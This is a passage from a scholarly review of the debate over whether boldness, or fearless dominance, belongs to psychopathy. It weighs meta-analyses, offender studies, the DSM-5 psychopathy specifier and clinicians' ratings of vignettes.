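The diagnostic argument supplies such a reason, starting from a long-standing complaint about the American diagnostic manual. Crego and Widiger (2014), in *Psychopathy and the DSM*, recall that before 1980 the manual described antisocial personality in a paragraph, and clinicians judged by impression whether a patient matched it. The manual warned that "a mere history of repeated legal or social offenses is not sufficient". In 1980 it adopted behavioural criteria, which moved the diagnosis closer to such a history.

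The argument runs as follows:

1. Psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder are different conditions.
2. The criteria for the disorder already cover disinhibition well and meanness to some extent, but they hardly touch boldness.
3. Without boldness, psychopathy would consist only of disinhibition and meanness.

Psychopathy would then be largely the same thing as antisocial personality disorder, which contradicts the starting point.

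The weak point in this argument is the phrase "to some extent". Patrick considers lack of remorse the only criterion that measures meanness directly, while others, such as deceitfulness and aggressiveness, measure it less cleanly. A critic could therefore define psychopathy as antisocial personality disorder with much more callousness, which would distinguish the two without mentioning boldness. Data are needed to determine whether boldness adds anything.

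In a 2014 study of more than 300 male offenders from two correctional settings, Noah Venables, Jason Hall and Patrick tested how well each of the three triarchic traits predicted the men's PCL-R scores and their symptoms of antisocial personality disorder. Meanness and disinhibition predicted both. Boldness improved the prediction of PCL-R scores after the researchers accounted for the other two traits, but it did not improve the prediction of antisocial personality disorder. According to Berg and colleagues, two other teams, including Murphy's, have also found that boldness helps predict PCL-R scores beyond what features of the disorder predict.

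This pattern supports the diagnostic argument, although the contribution of boldness is not large. In Patrick's own prison sample, boldness alone accounted for about 4% of the variance in total PCL-R scores. It also made a separate contribution to the part of the PCL-R that covers early behaviour problems, aggression and reoffending, so its link with the checklist was not limited to a pleasant manner.

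Patrick's second comparison is between the PPI and the Levenson scale, a questionnaire with no boldness items. In one large sample, the PPI correlated .43 with total PCL-R scores, while the Levenson scale correlated .30. The PPI is also much longer and covers more traits, so boldness may not explain the whole difference.

The main objection is that the extra prediction may come from overlap with items already in the PCL-R. Boldness was most closely related to the interpersonal part, the four items on charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation. A prisoner who describes himself on a questionnaire as persuasive and sure of himself will often strike an interviewer as charming and grandiose, so the two scores record some of the same behaviour. A critic can say that these items already separate psychopathy from antisocial personality disorder, without any need to add courage, optimism or resistance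 to stress.

Defenders of boldness can answer that a critic who accepts those items has already accepted part of boldness under another name. That seems right for the social half of the trait, but it gives much less support to fearlessness, the half that comes from Lykken. To show that fearlessness matters, a researcher would need to compare men with equal interpersonal scores and find that those who are harder to frighten are more psychopathic in other respects.

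Comparisons between types of offender seem, at first, to give stronger support to the view that boldness is part of psychopathy. Norman Poythress and colleagues studied offenders who all met the criteria for antisocial personality disorder and sorted them into groups by their personality and PCL-R scores. *The Role of Fearless Dominance in Psychopathy* reports that the primary psychopaths scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on fearless dominance than the men who had the disorder without psychopathy. A randomly chosen primary psychopath would outscore a randomly chosen man from the other group about 70% of the time.

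Poythress's team had used anxiety and harm avoidance to form the groups, so the primary psychopaths were bound to look calm. Lilienfeld, Patrick and their colleagues reply that the two groups also differed by 0.64 standard deviations on Social Potency, which measures influence over people. An earlier study by Brian Hicks and colleagues is more vulnerable to the same problem because it estimated fearless dominance from the same personality questionnaire it had used to sort psychopathic prisoners into types.

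The results for secondary psychopaths are less favourable to this case. In Poythress's data they scored 0.58 standard deviations below the primary psychopaths on boldness, and only about 0.15 above the men without psychopathy. In Hicks's data the corresponding group scored about 0.15 below the nonpsychopathic prisoners. Boldness thus distinguishes primary psychopaths from ordinary offenders, but it barely distinguishes secondary psychopaths, if at all, even though they also have high PCL-R ratings.

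Berg and colleagues describe boldness as a crucial and probably necessary part of the classical disorder, but never sufficient for it. "Necessary" is too strong if secondary psychopaths are included. It can be true only if primary psychopathy is the real condition and the anxious, hot-tempered men have something else. Clinicians have long said this, and Lykken's hypothesis was only about the primary type, but these comparisons cannot settle which group should be called psychopaths.

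### The specifier in DSM-5

The American Psychiatric Association gave boldness a small official role in 2013, in the fifth edition of its manual, DSM-5. Clinicians can add a label, called a specifier, to a diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder to mark a form "with psychopathic features". The specifier requires low anxiousness, low withdrawal from other people and high attention seeking. The accompanying text mentions a lack of anxiety or fear and "a bold interpersonal style that may mask maladaptive behaviors", a phrase that clearly echoes Cleckley.

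Even critics such as Miller, Lamkin and colleagues describe the DSM-5 psychopathy specifier as an attempt to capture fearless dominance, or boldness (*A test of the empirical profile and coherence of the DSM-5 psychopathy specifier*, 2018).

The institutional argument is that the manual's editors would not have used boldness to distinguish psychopathy unless informed clinicians and researchers saw it as characteristic. The specifier also fits the diagnostic argument closely. To diagnose the version of antisocial personality disorder that includes it, the clinician first looks for at least six of seven traits, such as callousness, deceitfulness, impulsivity and risk taking, which correspond roughly to meanness and disinhibition. The clinician then adds the psychopathic label if the patient is also calm, outgoing and attention-seeking.

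The specifier's position in the manual limits the strength of this argument. It is part of an alternative model of personality disorders in Section III, which contains proposals that need further study. The standard criteria for antisocial personality disorder, in Section II, have no psychopathy specifier. A psychiatrist who follows them can give the same diagnosis to Cleckley's charming cheque-writer and to an anxious, violent burglar.

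The specifier is not independent support for the triarchic model, because the manual and the model partly reflect the same person's judgement. Krueger, one of the model's three authors, also belonged to the group that drafted the alternative system. His membership doesn't make the decision to include the specifier wrong.

The three traits also don't include fearlessness in the face of danger, although the text mentions fear. The closest trait, risk taking, counts towards the basic diagnosis instead. A man who is terrified of heights and needles could qualify for the psychopathic label if he rarely worried, enjoyed company and liked being the centre of attention.

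## The case that boldness is a healthy trait wrongly included

Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam see a serious problem with counting boldness as part of psychopathy. A man who rarely worries, enjoys company and likes being the centre of attention could just as easily be a popular head teacher as a psychopath. If a trait is common among happy, successful people and does little harm to anyone, it seems an odd thing to look for when diagnosing a disorder.

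### What fearless dominance goes with

Their main evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. *An Examination of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory's Nomological Network* (Miller and Lynam, 2011) combined 61 samples from 49 publications, including students, prisoners, psychiatric patients and members of the public. A nomological network is the set of things a measure should correlate with if it measures what its makers intended. Miller and Lynam based theirs mainly on research using the PCL-R, so it gives heavy weight to crime, aggression and impulsivity.

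The table gives the average correlations for the PPI's two broad dimensions, which were almost unrelated to each other (.05).

| Outcome | Fearless dominance | Self-centred impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| Total score on other psychopathy measures | .16 | .51 |
| Antisocial behaviour | .12 | .36 |
| Aggression | −.04 | .42 |
| Substance use | .07 | .26 |
| Symptoms of antisocial personality disorder | .07 | .53 |
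| Distress, such as anxiety and low mood | −.34 | .29 |

Of 100 people with above-average self-centred impulsivity, about 64 would also be above average in aggression. Of 100 people with above-average fearless dominance, about 49 would be, as expected if the two traits were unrelated. Only about 39 of these bold people would have above-average distress.

Including boldness in the total score also did little to improve prediction. The whole PPI correlated .51 with other psychopathy measures, the same as self-centred impulsivity alone, and it correlated less strongly with aggression (.33 against .42). These averages come from partly different samples and can't show whether boldness makes an already callous or reckless person worse, but they suggest that adding a boldness score to the rest does little to help predict aggression.

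Some researchers had proposed that fearless dominance measures the same thing as Factor 1 of the PCL-R, the interpersonal and affective traits. Miller and Lynam found that fearless dominance correlated only .23 on average with Factor 1 and similar scales, and even less in studies that used the PCL-R or its variants. Two measures of the same trait should correlate much more strongly, even if one is a questionnaire and the other an interview.

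The choice of outcomes matters a great deal, and Miller and Lynam acknowledge that a researcher who started from Lykken's theory might prefer different ones. They also left out unpublished studies, but this is unlikely to explain the near-zero correlations for boldness, because journals' preference for positive results usually makes pooled correlations too large.

### Boldness in Big Five terms

The Big Five model describes personality by neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and distress), extraversion, openness to experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In the pooled data, fearless dominance correlated −.50 with neuroticism and .50 with extraversion. It correlated more weakly with openness (.25), barely with agreeableness (−.10), and not at all with conscientiousness. Miller and Lynam therefore call it "stable extraversion".

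Self-centred impulsivity has a very different profile, correlating −.49 with agreeableness and −.51 with conscientiousness. Miller and Lynam regard low agreeableness and low conscientiousness as the traits that matter in psychopathy, and these correspond roughly to meanness and disinhibition, respectively. Crego and Widiger read the PCL-R in similar terms, with Factor 1 mostly measuring disagreeableness and Factor 2 adding low conscientiousness.

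A paramedic who scores high on fearless dominance and about average on everything else might sleep well after a bad shift, talk easily to frightened strangers, and volunteer to run the training day. She would be about as honest as her colleagues. Miller and Lynam point out that calm, sociable people tend to function well in many areas of life, and that the profile of fearless dominance looks more like that of happiness or self-esteem than psychopathy. They think high scorers may be among the healthier members of a population.

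Defenders of boldness have themselves published findings that suggest it is a healthy trait. Lilienfeld and Watts (2016), in *Fearless Dominance*, cite studies linking it to everyday acts of heroism and to historians' ratings of how well American presidents led. They take these results as a sign that psychopathy has a successful side. Miller and Lynam would say that the results concern confident people, most of whom aren't psychopathic.

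"Stable extraversion" does leave out sensation seeking, the appetite for novel and risky experiences, which also correlated .47 with fearless dominance. Miller and Lynam explain this correlation by noting that sensation seekers, too, are extraverted and low in neuroticism. But a taste for danger is different from being calm and sociable, even if extraverts are more likely to have it. The paramedic might also race motorcycles, which a reader would not predict from a description of her as calm and sociable.

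### Is it Lykken's kind of fearlessness?

Miller and Lynam also doubt that fearless dominance measures the trait in Lykken's hypothesis. Lykken expected primary psychopaths to be low in fear specifically, whereas people high in fearless dominance report less anger and sadness as well as less anxiety.

Correlations with constraint, a broad personality dimension, also suggest that fearless dominance differs from Lykken's fearlessness. Constraint includes a harm avoidance scale based on Lykken's own forced-choice questionnaire, so if fearless dominance were the fearlessness he described, it should have a strong negative correlation with constraint. The pooled correlation was only −.17, compared with −.54 for self-centred impulsivity. This is a weak test, because constraint also covers kinds of caution and self-control other than avoiding danger.

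Their third and most damaging objection is that boldness correlates at only .12 with antisocial behaviour. On Lykken's theory, some fearless children become heroes, but fearless people should break more rules on average. The correlation is in the right direction but very small for a trait that is supposed to be the root of psychopathy.

The physical evidence was also briefly in dispute. Miller and Lynam averaged three studies of startle potentiation, the strengthening of the blink under threat, and found a correlation with fearless dominance of −.05, which could easily have been chance. In their 2012 reply, Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues added three studies the meta-analysis had omitted, and the average became −.17 (confidence interval −.24 to −.09). They also cite a correlation of −.41 between fearless dominance and a questionnaire about specific fears. So bold people probably react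 a little less to threats, and they certainly describe themselves as less fearful. But a correlation of −.17 accounts for only 3% of the variance, so most of what the scale measures must be something other than a weak startle.

### The argument from impairment

Even if fearless dominance measured fearlessness perfectly, it would not have to be part of psychopathy. Miller and Lynam's wider argument concerns what a disorder is, and it comes down to this:

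1. A personality disorder involves impairment, meaning that it damages the person's own life or other people's.
2. A trait that helps to define a disorder should go with that impairment, so that people with more of the trait are generally worse off or do more harm.
3. Boldness does not go with impairment.

If all three are true, boldness does not help to define psychopathy.

The pooled correlations support the last premise. For the second, Miller and Lynam quote Hare and a colleague, who observed that psychiatrists define disorders by what has gone wrong with a person, not by what has gone right. They also cite Cleckley, whose patients supply the best historical evidence for boldness. Cleckley compared the psychopath with 11 other kinds of people whom a doctor might confuse with him, including the psychotic patient, the ordinary criminal, the alcoholic and the "erratic man of genius", but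 he did not include the healthy, successful person. Miller and Lynam say that healthy, successful people are the ones most likely to be confused with psychopaths when a measure like fearless dominance is used.

This last point is weaker than it seems, because Cleckley clearly knew that a doctor could mistake a psychopathic patient for a healthy man. He may have left healthy people off the list because a few months of a patient's life history would be enough to tell them apart. But that also supports Miller and Lynam, since the doctor would then recognize the patient by his history of lies, debts and abandoned jobs rather than by his charm.

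### The reply from Lilienfeld and his colleagues

Lilienfeld and his five co-authors object that the argument is nearly a tautology. If psychologists decide in advance that psychopathy is entirely harmful, any healthy trait they find in it will look like a mistake in the questionnaire. They want the question settled "by data, not by fiat".

Their opening example is hypomania, a milder form of mania marked by raised mood and energy. One hypomania questionnaire includes a group of items about feeling successful and free of fear. Scores on these items correlated .26 with hypomanic symptoms, but also .29 with well-being and −.15 with depression. Nobody would conclude from the last two correlations that confidence doesn't belong in a description of hypomania.

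The example answers the second premise well, because it shows that one feature of a disorder can be pleasant or useful while the disorder as a whole does damage. It doesn't challenge the first premise, since hypomania can still ruin someone's finances. The comparison also makes a stronger case for including boldness than the data support. Elation drives a hypomanic person to spend his savings, whereas a bold person without other psychopathic traits seems to do little harm.

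Lilienfeld, Patrick and colleagues give a similar answer about Cleckley's "mask". Miller and Lynam had objected that nothing pathological lies behind fearless dominance, because it is unrelated to the PPI's more harmful dimension. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that a mask is supposed to look healthy. Fearless dominance measures only the mask, and other scales measure the dishonesty and recklessness behind it. On this view, neither boldness nor disinhibition alone makes someone a psychopath.

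In *Is Psychopathy a Syndrome?*, Lilienfeld (2013) developed this into a theory. Most doctors use "syndrome" for a set of signs that tend to occur together, as sweating and terror do in a panic attack. Lilienfeld suggested that psychopathy is instead a compound of largely unrelated traits, which people notice because the combination is so striking. When a cold, reckless man is also charming, his charm hides a danger that people would otherwise recognize.

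This would explain why boldness correlates so weakly with the other traits, but it also makes the claim harder to test with ordinary correlations. If the combination is what matters, boldness should make callous or impulsive people worse, or at least different, in a way that adding up their scores would miss. In 2012 the evidence for that was poor. Lilienfeld and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that published tests had found no significant interaction between the PPI's two dimensions, though they hoped later studies would.

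They also say that the spiteful, impulsive psychopath Miller and Lynam describe would make a hopeless con artist. Miller and Lynam had related evidence from psychologists and lawyers who had rated the personalities of successful psychopaths. These psychopaths differed from criminal ones mainly in being more conscientious, and were still thoroughly disagreeable. Self-discipline may therefore do more than boldness to keep a psychopath out of prison, but the comparison doesn't show that a timid psychopath could charm his victims.

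The reply disputes the third premise by citing correlations that the meta-analysis had missed or obscured by averaging. In five studies with 1,274 participants, fearless dominance correlated .53 with the interpersonal and affective half of a self-report questionnaire that Hare developed, and .40 with the half about an impulsive and antisocial lifestyle. It also correlated between .46 and .57 with total scores on the Elemental Psychopathy Assessment, a questionnaire that Lynam, Miller and others had written themselves.

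The last result is awkward for Miller and Lynam because their own questionnaire includes scales for self-assurance and invulnerability. But agreement between questionnaires shows only that several teams thought bold traits belonged in psychopathy. It doesn't refute the third premise, that those traits do no damage.

The figures on aggression bear more directly on that premise. In one study of offenders, fearless dominance correlated .26 with planned, goal-directed aggression and a nonsignificant .13 with the angry, reactive kind. Miller and Lynam had averaged different forms of aggression within each study, which could hide a link with one of them. If the finding is sound, a bold offender may be somewhat more likely to rob a man for his wallet but no more likely to hit him over an insult. But the correlation is modest and based on offenders' own reports, so it is weak evidence against 20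 pooled results that average about zero.

The reply also accuses Miller and Lynam of reducing psychopathy to antisocial personality disorder. That seems unfair, since they regret that so many PPI studies leave out Coldheartedness, the subscale for lack of sympathy and guilt. A definition that included coldness would still differ from the psychiatric diagnosis, even without boldness.

### The rejoinder and a fallback

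Lynam and Miller replied in the same issue of the journal. According to Lilienfeld and Watts's summary, Lynam and Miller argued that psychopathy goes with failure by definition, so linking it to healthy traits makes no sense. Stated that way, the argument is again open to the charge of tautology.

Weiss, Crowe and colleagues (2019), including Lynam, Miller and Lilienfeld, give a more careful version of this argument in *Examining hypothesized interactive and curvilinear relations between psychopathic traits and externalizing problems*. On this account, Lynam and Miller would accept boldness as part of psychopathy if it led to harm, whether directly, only at extreme levels, only in combination with other traits, or by hiding those traits from other people. They reject keeping it in the definition just because Cleckley or anyone else once described it. They value old descriptions only as a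 guide to traits that have consequences.

This is a better argument than the one their opponents attribute to them, because evidence could prove it wrong. It also narrows the disagreement, since most defenders of boldness agree that harmful outcomes are relevant. But they also consider factors such as classic descriptions, correlations with other psychopathy questionnaires, and usefulness to clinicians.

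Miller and Lynam had already offered a fallback position in the meta-analysis. Boldness might be a feature that sometimes accompanies psychopathy, or a specifier that marks one form of it, without being part of the condition. Suppose two swindlers are equally callous and dishonest. One sells fake investments in person, and the other is so nervous that he works only by email. On the fallback view, both are psychopaths, and boldness explains why their methods differ.

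Lilienfeld, in his compound theory, instead predicts that observers will see someone as psychopathic only if he combines boldness with meanness, disinhibition or both, so they would see the nervous swindler as some other kind of crook. Neither side would call the merely confident paramedic a psychopath, but they disagree about the anxious, cold-hearted swindler and the many prisoners like him.

Both sides can find support in the DSM-5 specifier, which was introduced two years after the meta-analysis first appeared. The specifier treats boldness as an addition to another diagnosis, much as Miller and Lynam suggested, but its name implies that boldness is what distinguishes psychopathy. Fuller, Gatner and Douglas (2022), in *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier*, trace the controversy over the specifier to its overlap with boldness.

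### Four meanings of "core"

Much of the exchange is about whether boldness is "core" or "central" to psychopathy, and the two sides do not always mean the same thing by these terms.

Calling boldness a core trait of psychopathy may mean only that most psychopaths are bold. Cleckley's case histories and the other classic descriptions are evidence for this claim. To test it properly, researchers would have to identify psychopaths without using boldness and then measure how bold they are. Even if most of them were bold, Miller and Lynam would not be satisfied, since a trait can be typical of people with a disorder without being part of what is wrong with them.

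"Core" can also mean diagnostic, but how well a trait distinguishes psychopaths from other people depends on who those other people are. Crego and Widiger describe a trial of diagnostic criteria at four sites in preparation for the 1994 edition of the DSM. Arrests and convictions were associated with psychopathy in the three clinical settings but not in prison, where many people who aren't psychopaths have them too. Arrogance, glib charm and lack of empathy were more useful for identifying psychopaths in prison than in the clinics. Boldness may likewise help to distinguish primary psychopaths from anxious, impulsive prisoners but be useless for distinguishing a psychopath from a confident colleague.

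Lykken treated fearlessness as core to psychopathy because he thought it caused the condition. *Psychopathy and Pride* describes it as both the "source trait" of psychopathy in his model and its core mechanism. But a cause need not be part of the condition it produces. Smoking causes lung cancer but is not a symptom of it, and a doctor can diagnose the cancer in someone who has never smoked. Lykken could therefore be right about how primary psychopathy begins even if Miller and Lynam are right to leave boldness out of the definition. Boldness could also be typical of psychopaths, and useful for recognising them, without causing their psychopathy.

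By a core trait, Miller and Lynam mostly mean one that is needed for the harm. Meanness and disinhibition meet that standard much better than boldness, which qualifies only through its effect on the other two. Masking is the most natural candidate for that effect, yet Weiss and colleagues note that hardly anyone has tested it. A researcher could compare offenders who are equally callous, dishonest and impulsive to see whether the bolder ones deceived more victims, avoided capture longer, or were more likely to persuade a parole board that they were safe to release.

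## What the data say about boldness as a core feature

Few researchers have tried that comparison, but others have tested several simpler predictions. If boldness is a core feature of psychopathy, bold people should score higher on other psychopathy measures. Boldness should also help predict harm, at least in people who are already callous or reckless, and people who know about psychopathy should see boldness as psychopathic.

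### Agreement with other measures

Marcus, Fulton and Edens (2013) pooled the research on the PPI again in *The two-factor model of psychopathic personality* and broadly confirmed Miller and Lynam's findings. Fearless dominance had little or no relationship with self-centred impulsivity, and it did not correlate highly with most other measures of psychopathy. The one clear exception was Hare's early self-report questionnaire. Berg and colleagues point out that fearless dominance had moderate to large correlations with both halves of that questionnaire, but only weak ones with the PCL-R.

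In 2016 Lilienfeld and colleagues published a meta-analysis that left out the PCL-R and every measure derived from it, because Hare had developed the checklist for prisoners and it might give too little weight to poise and emotional resilience. They combined 32 samples totaling 10,693 people. Boldness correlated .39 with the remaining psychopathy measures and .44 with the well-validated ones. They found no support for the view that boldness is less closely related to psychopathy than meanness and disinhibition are.

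Both results can be true because the measures cover different traits. Suppose a psychologist writes 40 questions about lying, cruelty and recklessness, and confident people score no higher than anyone else. If a colleague then adds 20 questions about charm and steady nerves, confident people will score higher on "psychopathy" even though their behaviour hasn't changed. The Levenson scale, which has no boldness items, is like the first questionnaire. The Elemental Psychopathy Assessment, which has scales for self-assurance and invulnerability, is closer to the second.

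Researchers should not test one part of a scale against a total that includes it, because the part contributes to the total. If a total is the sum of three unrelated traits that vary equally, each trait will correlate .58 with it, even if it has nothing to do with psychopathy. Figures from a study of 1,565 offenders show this problem in the PPI. Fearless dominance correlated −.06 with self-centred impulsivity and .14 with Coldheartedness. Given these correlations and the spread of the scores, fearless dominance should correlate about .5 with the sum of all three, but only about −.02 with the sum of the other two.

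The 2016 analysis avoided the direct form of this mistake by comparing boldness with questionnaires written by other people. But if those questionnaires contain similar items, part of the .39 correlation comes from that overlap. Neither this figure nor the weak correlation with the PCL-R, from which Hare left out most bold traits, can show whether those traits belong in a measure of psychopathy. Part of the difference between the two correlations probably also comes from comparing a questionnaire with an interview-based rating.

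A later meta-analysis of the triarchic model was less favourable to boldness. Sleep, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *An examination of the Triarchic Model of psychopathy's nomological network*, found that meanness and disinhibition both agreed well with other models of psychopathy but were hard to tell apart. Boldness was most strongly related to signs of healthy functioning.

Fearless dominance may not be a single trait among offenders, the group that matters most to this dispute. *Evaluating the Structure of Psychopathic Personality Traits* pooled PPI data from more than 18,000 people and found general support for the usual two dimensions in the community. Among offenders, however, the Fearlessness subscale separated from the other two parts of fearless dominance. In one large offender sample, it was linked about equally to fearless dominance (.30) and self-centred impulsivity (.31). When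 offenders say they would enjoy a parachute jump, their answers may therefore reflect recklessness as much as low fear.

### What boldness adds to a psychopathy rating

In *Are Fearless Dominance Traits Superfluous in Operationalizing Psychopathy?* (2016), Murphy, Lilienfeld and colleagues studied 1,565 offenders, about half of them in prison and half in court-ordered drug treatment. They first predicted each person's PCL-R score from self-centred impulsivity and Coldheartedness, then added fearless dominance to see how much the prediction improved.

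Adding boldness explained about 6% more of the variance in total scores, or 5% more when the researchers used the triarchic traits instead. If two offenders were equally impulsive and coldhearted but one was a standard deviation bolder, the bolder one would score nearly 2 points higher on average on the 40-point checklist. This difference is modest, but the whole PPI explained only 16% of the variance among men, so boldness accounted for a good share of the questionnaire's predictive power.

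Most of the improvement was in the interpersonal items, such as charm and manipulation, where fearless dominance added 7%, self-centred impulsivity added 2% and Coldheartedness added nothing. Fearless dominance also added at most 4% to the affective items. This smaller gain matters because the objection that the two measures overlap is weaker for lack of remorse than for charm.

In a larger sample, boldness did not improve the prediction of antisocial personality disorder. This replicates the pattern that Venables, Hall and Patrick found in male offenders, and the replication supports the diagnostic argument for boldness.

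The results were much weaker for the female offenders, who made up about a sixth of the sample. The only meaningful improvement among them was 3% for the interpersonal items. Murphy and colleagues had not predicted a sex difference and want other teams to check it. They suggest that displays of dominance may do less to help a woman get her way, or that the PPI may measure boldness poorly in women. If the difference is real, boldness cannot be a core feature of psychopathy in general, at least as the PCL-R defines it.

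Murphy's study predicted one psychopathy score from another, both taken at about the same time. It did not test whether bold offenders went on to do more harm.

### Whether boldness makes other traits more dangerous

Weiss and colleagues tested that in 1,701 offenders from the same research project. The team included Miller and Lynam as well as Lilienfeld, so neither side could easily dismiss the design. They measured antisocial behaviour and substance use through interviews and questionnaires. They also obtained FBI arrest records for 1,087 of the offenders, covering a little over two years on average.

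Among the offenders, fearless dominance was unrelated to eight of the twelve outcomes. It had weak negative correlations with overall antisocial behaviour (−.08) and substance use (−.19). Its only positive correlation was with symptoms of conduct disorder in childhood (.13), which gives Lykken's hypothesis some support. Self-centred impulsivity correlated .64 with overall antisocial behaviour.

Defenders of boldness had expected weak results like these, because Lilienfeld's compound theory holds that the effect of boldness depends on a person's other traits, which statisticians call an interaction. In Weiss's analysis, an interaction of .10 would mean that the effect of one standard deviation of boldness grew by a tenth of a standard deviation for each additional standard deviation of self-centred impulsivity. The study had a 96% chance of detecting an interaction of about that size, but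 none of its four tests was significant. The largest estimate, for substance use, was negative.

Daniel Blonigen had proposed another possibility, that boldness does harm only at extreme levels. Steady nerves help a firefighter, for example, but a firefighter who is never afraid may get himself or others killed. If so, a graph of harm against boldness should curve upwards at the high end. Weiss and colleagues found no such curve. They did find one for self-centred impulsivity, whose link with antisocial behaviour grew stronger at high levels, so their method could detect this kind of curve.

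The arrest records are a poor basis for judging boldness. The study had only a 65% chance of detecting the predicted curve for arrests, compared with more than 95% for the other outcomes. Self-centred impulsivity, which everyone agrees is harmful and which was the most harmful trait in the study, did not predict arrests either.

Two studies from 2016 had already reached similar conclusions. In *Identifying Essential Features of Juvenile Psychopathy*, Vize and colleagues used data on boys followed from adolescence into adulthood. They tested whether early fearless dominance predicted later antisocial behaviour directly, in combination with other risk factors, in combination with self-centred impulsivity, or only at high levels. It did not in any of the four cases, and they recommended dropping it from psychopathy. Lykken's causal theory predicts that fearless boys should get into more trouble,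 so this result also counts against his theory. But the boys had not filled in the PPI, so the researchers estimated fearless dominance from other measures.

Gatner, Douglas and Hart tested students and found no interaction between boldness and disinhibition. They found a slight curve in the relationship between boldness and physical aggression but considered it too small to matter. But boldness did help predict risky behaviour and nonphysical victimisation after they controlled for meanness and disinhibition.

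Later studies have found only scattered exceptions. In data from 787 students and 596 people recruited online, Crowe (2020) found no curved relationships and only one significant interaction, between boldness and meanness in predicting substance use. Duvall (2024), in *Synergistic Effects between Triarchic Psychopathy Constructs and Diverse Forms of Antisocial Behavior*, reported that boldness and meanness together predicted antagonistic behaviour towards other people, but not crime, in 147 students. When researchers run many tests, a few will reach significance by chance, and 147 people is a small sample for detecting an interaction.

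The positive findings involve outcomes where confidence might help someone to exploit others or resist a therapist. Weiss and colleagues list earlier studies in which fearless dominance, combined with high self-centred impulsivity, was associated with sexually predatory attitudes, predatory aggression and treatment failure. The usual antisocial behaviour score largely reflects things that do not require charm, such as bar fights and drug problems.

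Berg and colleagues make a related objection to the negative studies. They see no reason why the healthy-looking part of psychopathy should predict general antisocial behaviour, the kind of criterion researchers have relied on. Murphy and colleagues suggest looking instead at con artistry, pimping and gang leadership. That is sensible, but they proposed it after the broader prediction had failed. Lilienfeld had hoped for an interaction, but the best test of it, in a paper he co-wrote, found none.

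*The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* (2025) found that psychopathy measures were more weakly related to sexual aggression the more boldness they captured, and more strongly related the more meanness or disinhibition they captured. Sexual aggression often involves charm or pressure, so it ought to be a good place to look for a harmful effect of boldness. Dolan (2025) reports in *Not all psychopathic traits are equal when it comes to sexual aggression* that the analysis covered 117 samples and 41,009 people.

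Dolan takes this to mean that boldness might reduce the risk, but the result does not show that. The researchers estimated how much of each questionnaire or checklist measured boldness, not how bold each person was. Even if boldness were unrelated to sexual aggression, a questionnaire with a third of its items on boldness would predict sexual aggression less well than one with none. The finding does suggest that boldness doesn't help identify sexually aggressive people, which still weakens the case for treating it as a core feature.

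By contrast, *Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* (2025) found that boldness predicted more antisocial behaviour and problematic substance use, along with better mood and less distress. The difference may arise because the statistical model controlled for disinhibition. Bold people are often a little less impulsive than others, which could hide a taste for risk unless researchers compare equally impulsive people. Meanness predicted none of the symptoms in the same model, so this study alone would give more reason to drop meanness from psychopathy than to drop boldness.

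### What clinicians and jurors think a psychopath is like

Berg, Lilienfeld and Martin Sellbom tested Lilienfeld's prediction about observers against professional opinion by asking 228 psychologists and graduate students to read short descriptions of a man called John. In one, John was charming, calm under pressure and drawn to exciting dangers. In another he was impulsive and short-tempered, and in a third he was cold and cruel. Others combined these traits. Participants rated how closely each description matched several disorders, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

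| John's traits | Classic psychopathy | Antisocial personality disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.20 | 1.42 |
| Disinhibited | 2.16 | 2.49 |
| Mean | 3.34 | 2.86 |
| Bold and disinhibited | 3.00 | 2.41 |
| Bold and mean | 3.73 | 2.73 |
| Disinhibited and mean | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| All three | 3.98 | 3.18 |

Adding boldness always raised the resemblance to classic psychopathy but never reliably raised the resemblance to antisocial personality disorder, as the defenders' diagnostic argument predicts. Boldness also mattered more than disinhibition once the other traits were present. Removing boldness from the full description lowered its score by 0.48 points, while removing disinhibition lowered it by only 0.25.

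But the results contradict the strong version of Lilienfeld's prediction, that nobody looks psychopathic without boldness. Participants rated the man who was only mean as more psychopathic than the one who was bold and disinhibited, and they gave 3.50 to the man who was mean and disinhibited but not bold. Removing meanness from the full description lowered the rating by 0.98 points, about twice as much as removing boldness. There is also no sign that boldness has a special effect when combined with the other traits. It raised the rating by 0.84 when added to disinhibition, 0.39 when added to meanness and 0.48 when added to both, so it had a smaller effect when the description already included meanness.

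Each participant read all seven descriptions and might have given higher ratings to longer ones. Berg and colleagues reasonably answer that ratings for borderline and histrionic personality disorder hardly rose as the descriptions gained traits. A different flaw is that the description of meanness included some of the daring that belongs to boldness, since the mean John "likes excitement and thrills" and would enjoy a dangerous car chase. This overlap could have made boldness look less important than it is.

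Three quarters of the participants had never published an article on psychopathy. Participants' confidence in their own knowledge was unrelated to their scores on a test of common misconceptions. Those who did better on the test were slightly more likely to consider boldness relevant (.23).

Miller and three colleagues showed academic clinical psychologists a profile of each triarchic trait in Big Five terms. The experts thought the bold profile resembled psychopathy less than the mean and disinhibited ones did, whereas Berg's participants had rated boldness and disinhibition about equally. The wording may explain the difference, because "charming" and "good at influencing other people" suggest a con man in a way that low neuroticism and high extraversion do not.

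People who deal with offenders tend to agree with Berg's participants. Berg and colleagues cite studies in which forensic staff described the typical psychopath as dominant, adventurous and emotionally stable. American jurors also associated psychopathy with boldness, as well as with high intelligence and a potential for violence. Jurors may have taken these associations from films. Forensic staff have met real offenders, but they too learned the word "psychopath" from other people, so a description they agree on could still be wrong.

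Gatner, Douglas and Hart (2017) asked 439 undergraduates to judge how similar the wording of the three triarchic traits was to the wording of two other models of psychopathy, one used to describe psychopathic personality in clinical settings and the other based on the Big Five. This kind of comparison can show whether researchers are using different words for the same trait, but not which definition is right, because a student can see that "dominant" is close to "bold" without knowing whether psychopaths are either.

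Specialists still divide psychopathy into different factors. *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure* (2025) derives the interpersonal, affective, lifestyle and antisocial factors of Hare's checklist from the triarchic questionnaire, with no separate boldness factor. *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* (2026) also has four factors, but boldness is one of them.

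### Presidents and other good outcomes

In the best-known study of boldness and success, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) used existing personality ratings by biographers and other experts to estimate the fearless dominance of the 42 US presidents up to George W. Bush. Presidents with higher estimates tended to do better in historians' surveys of presidential performance.

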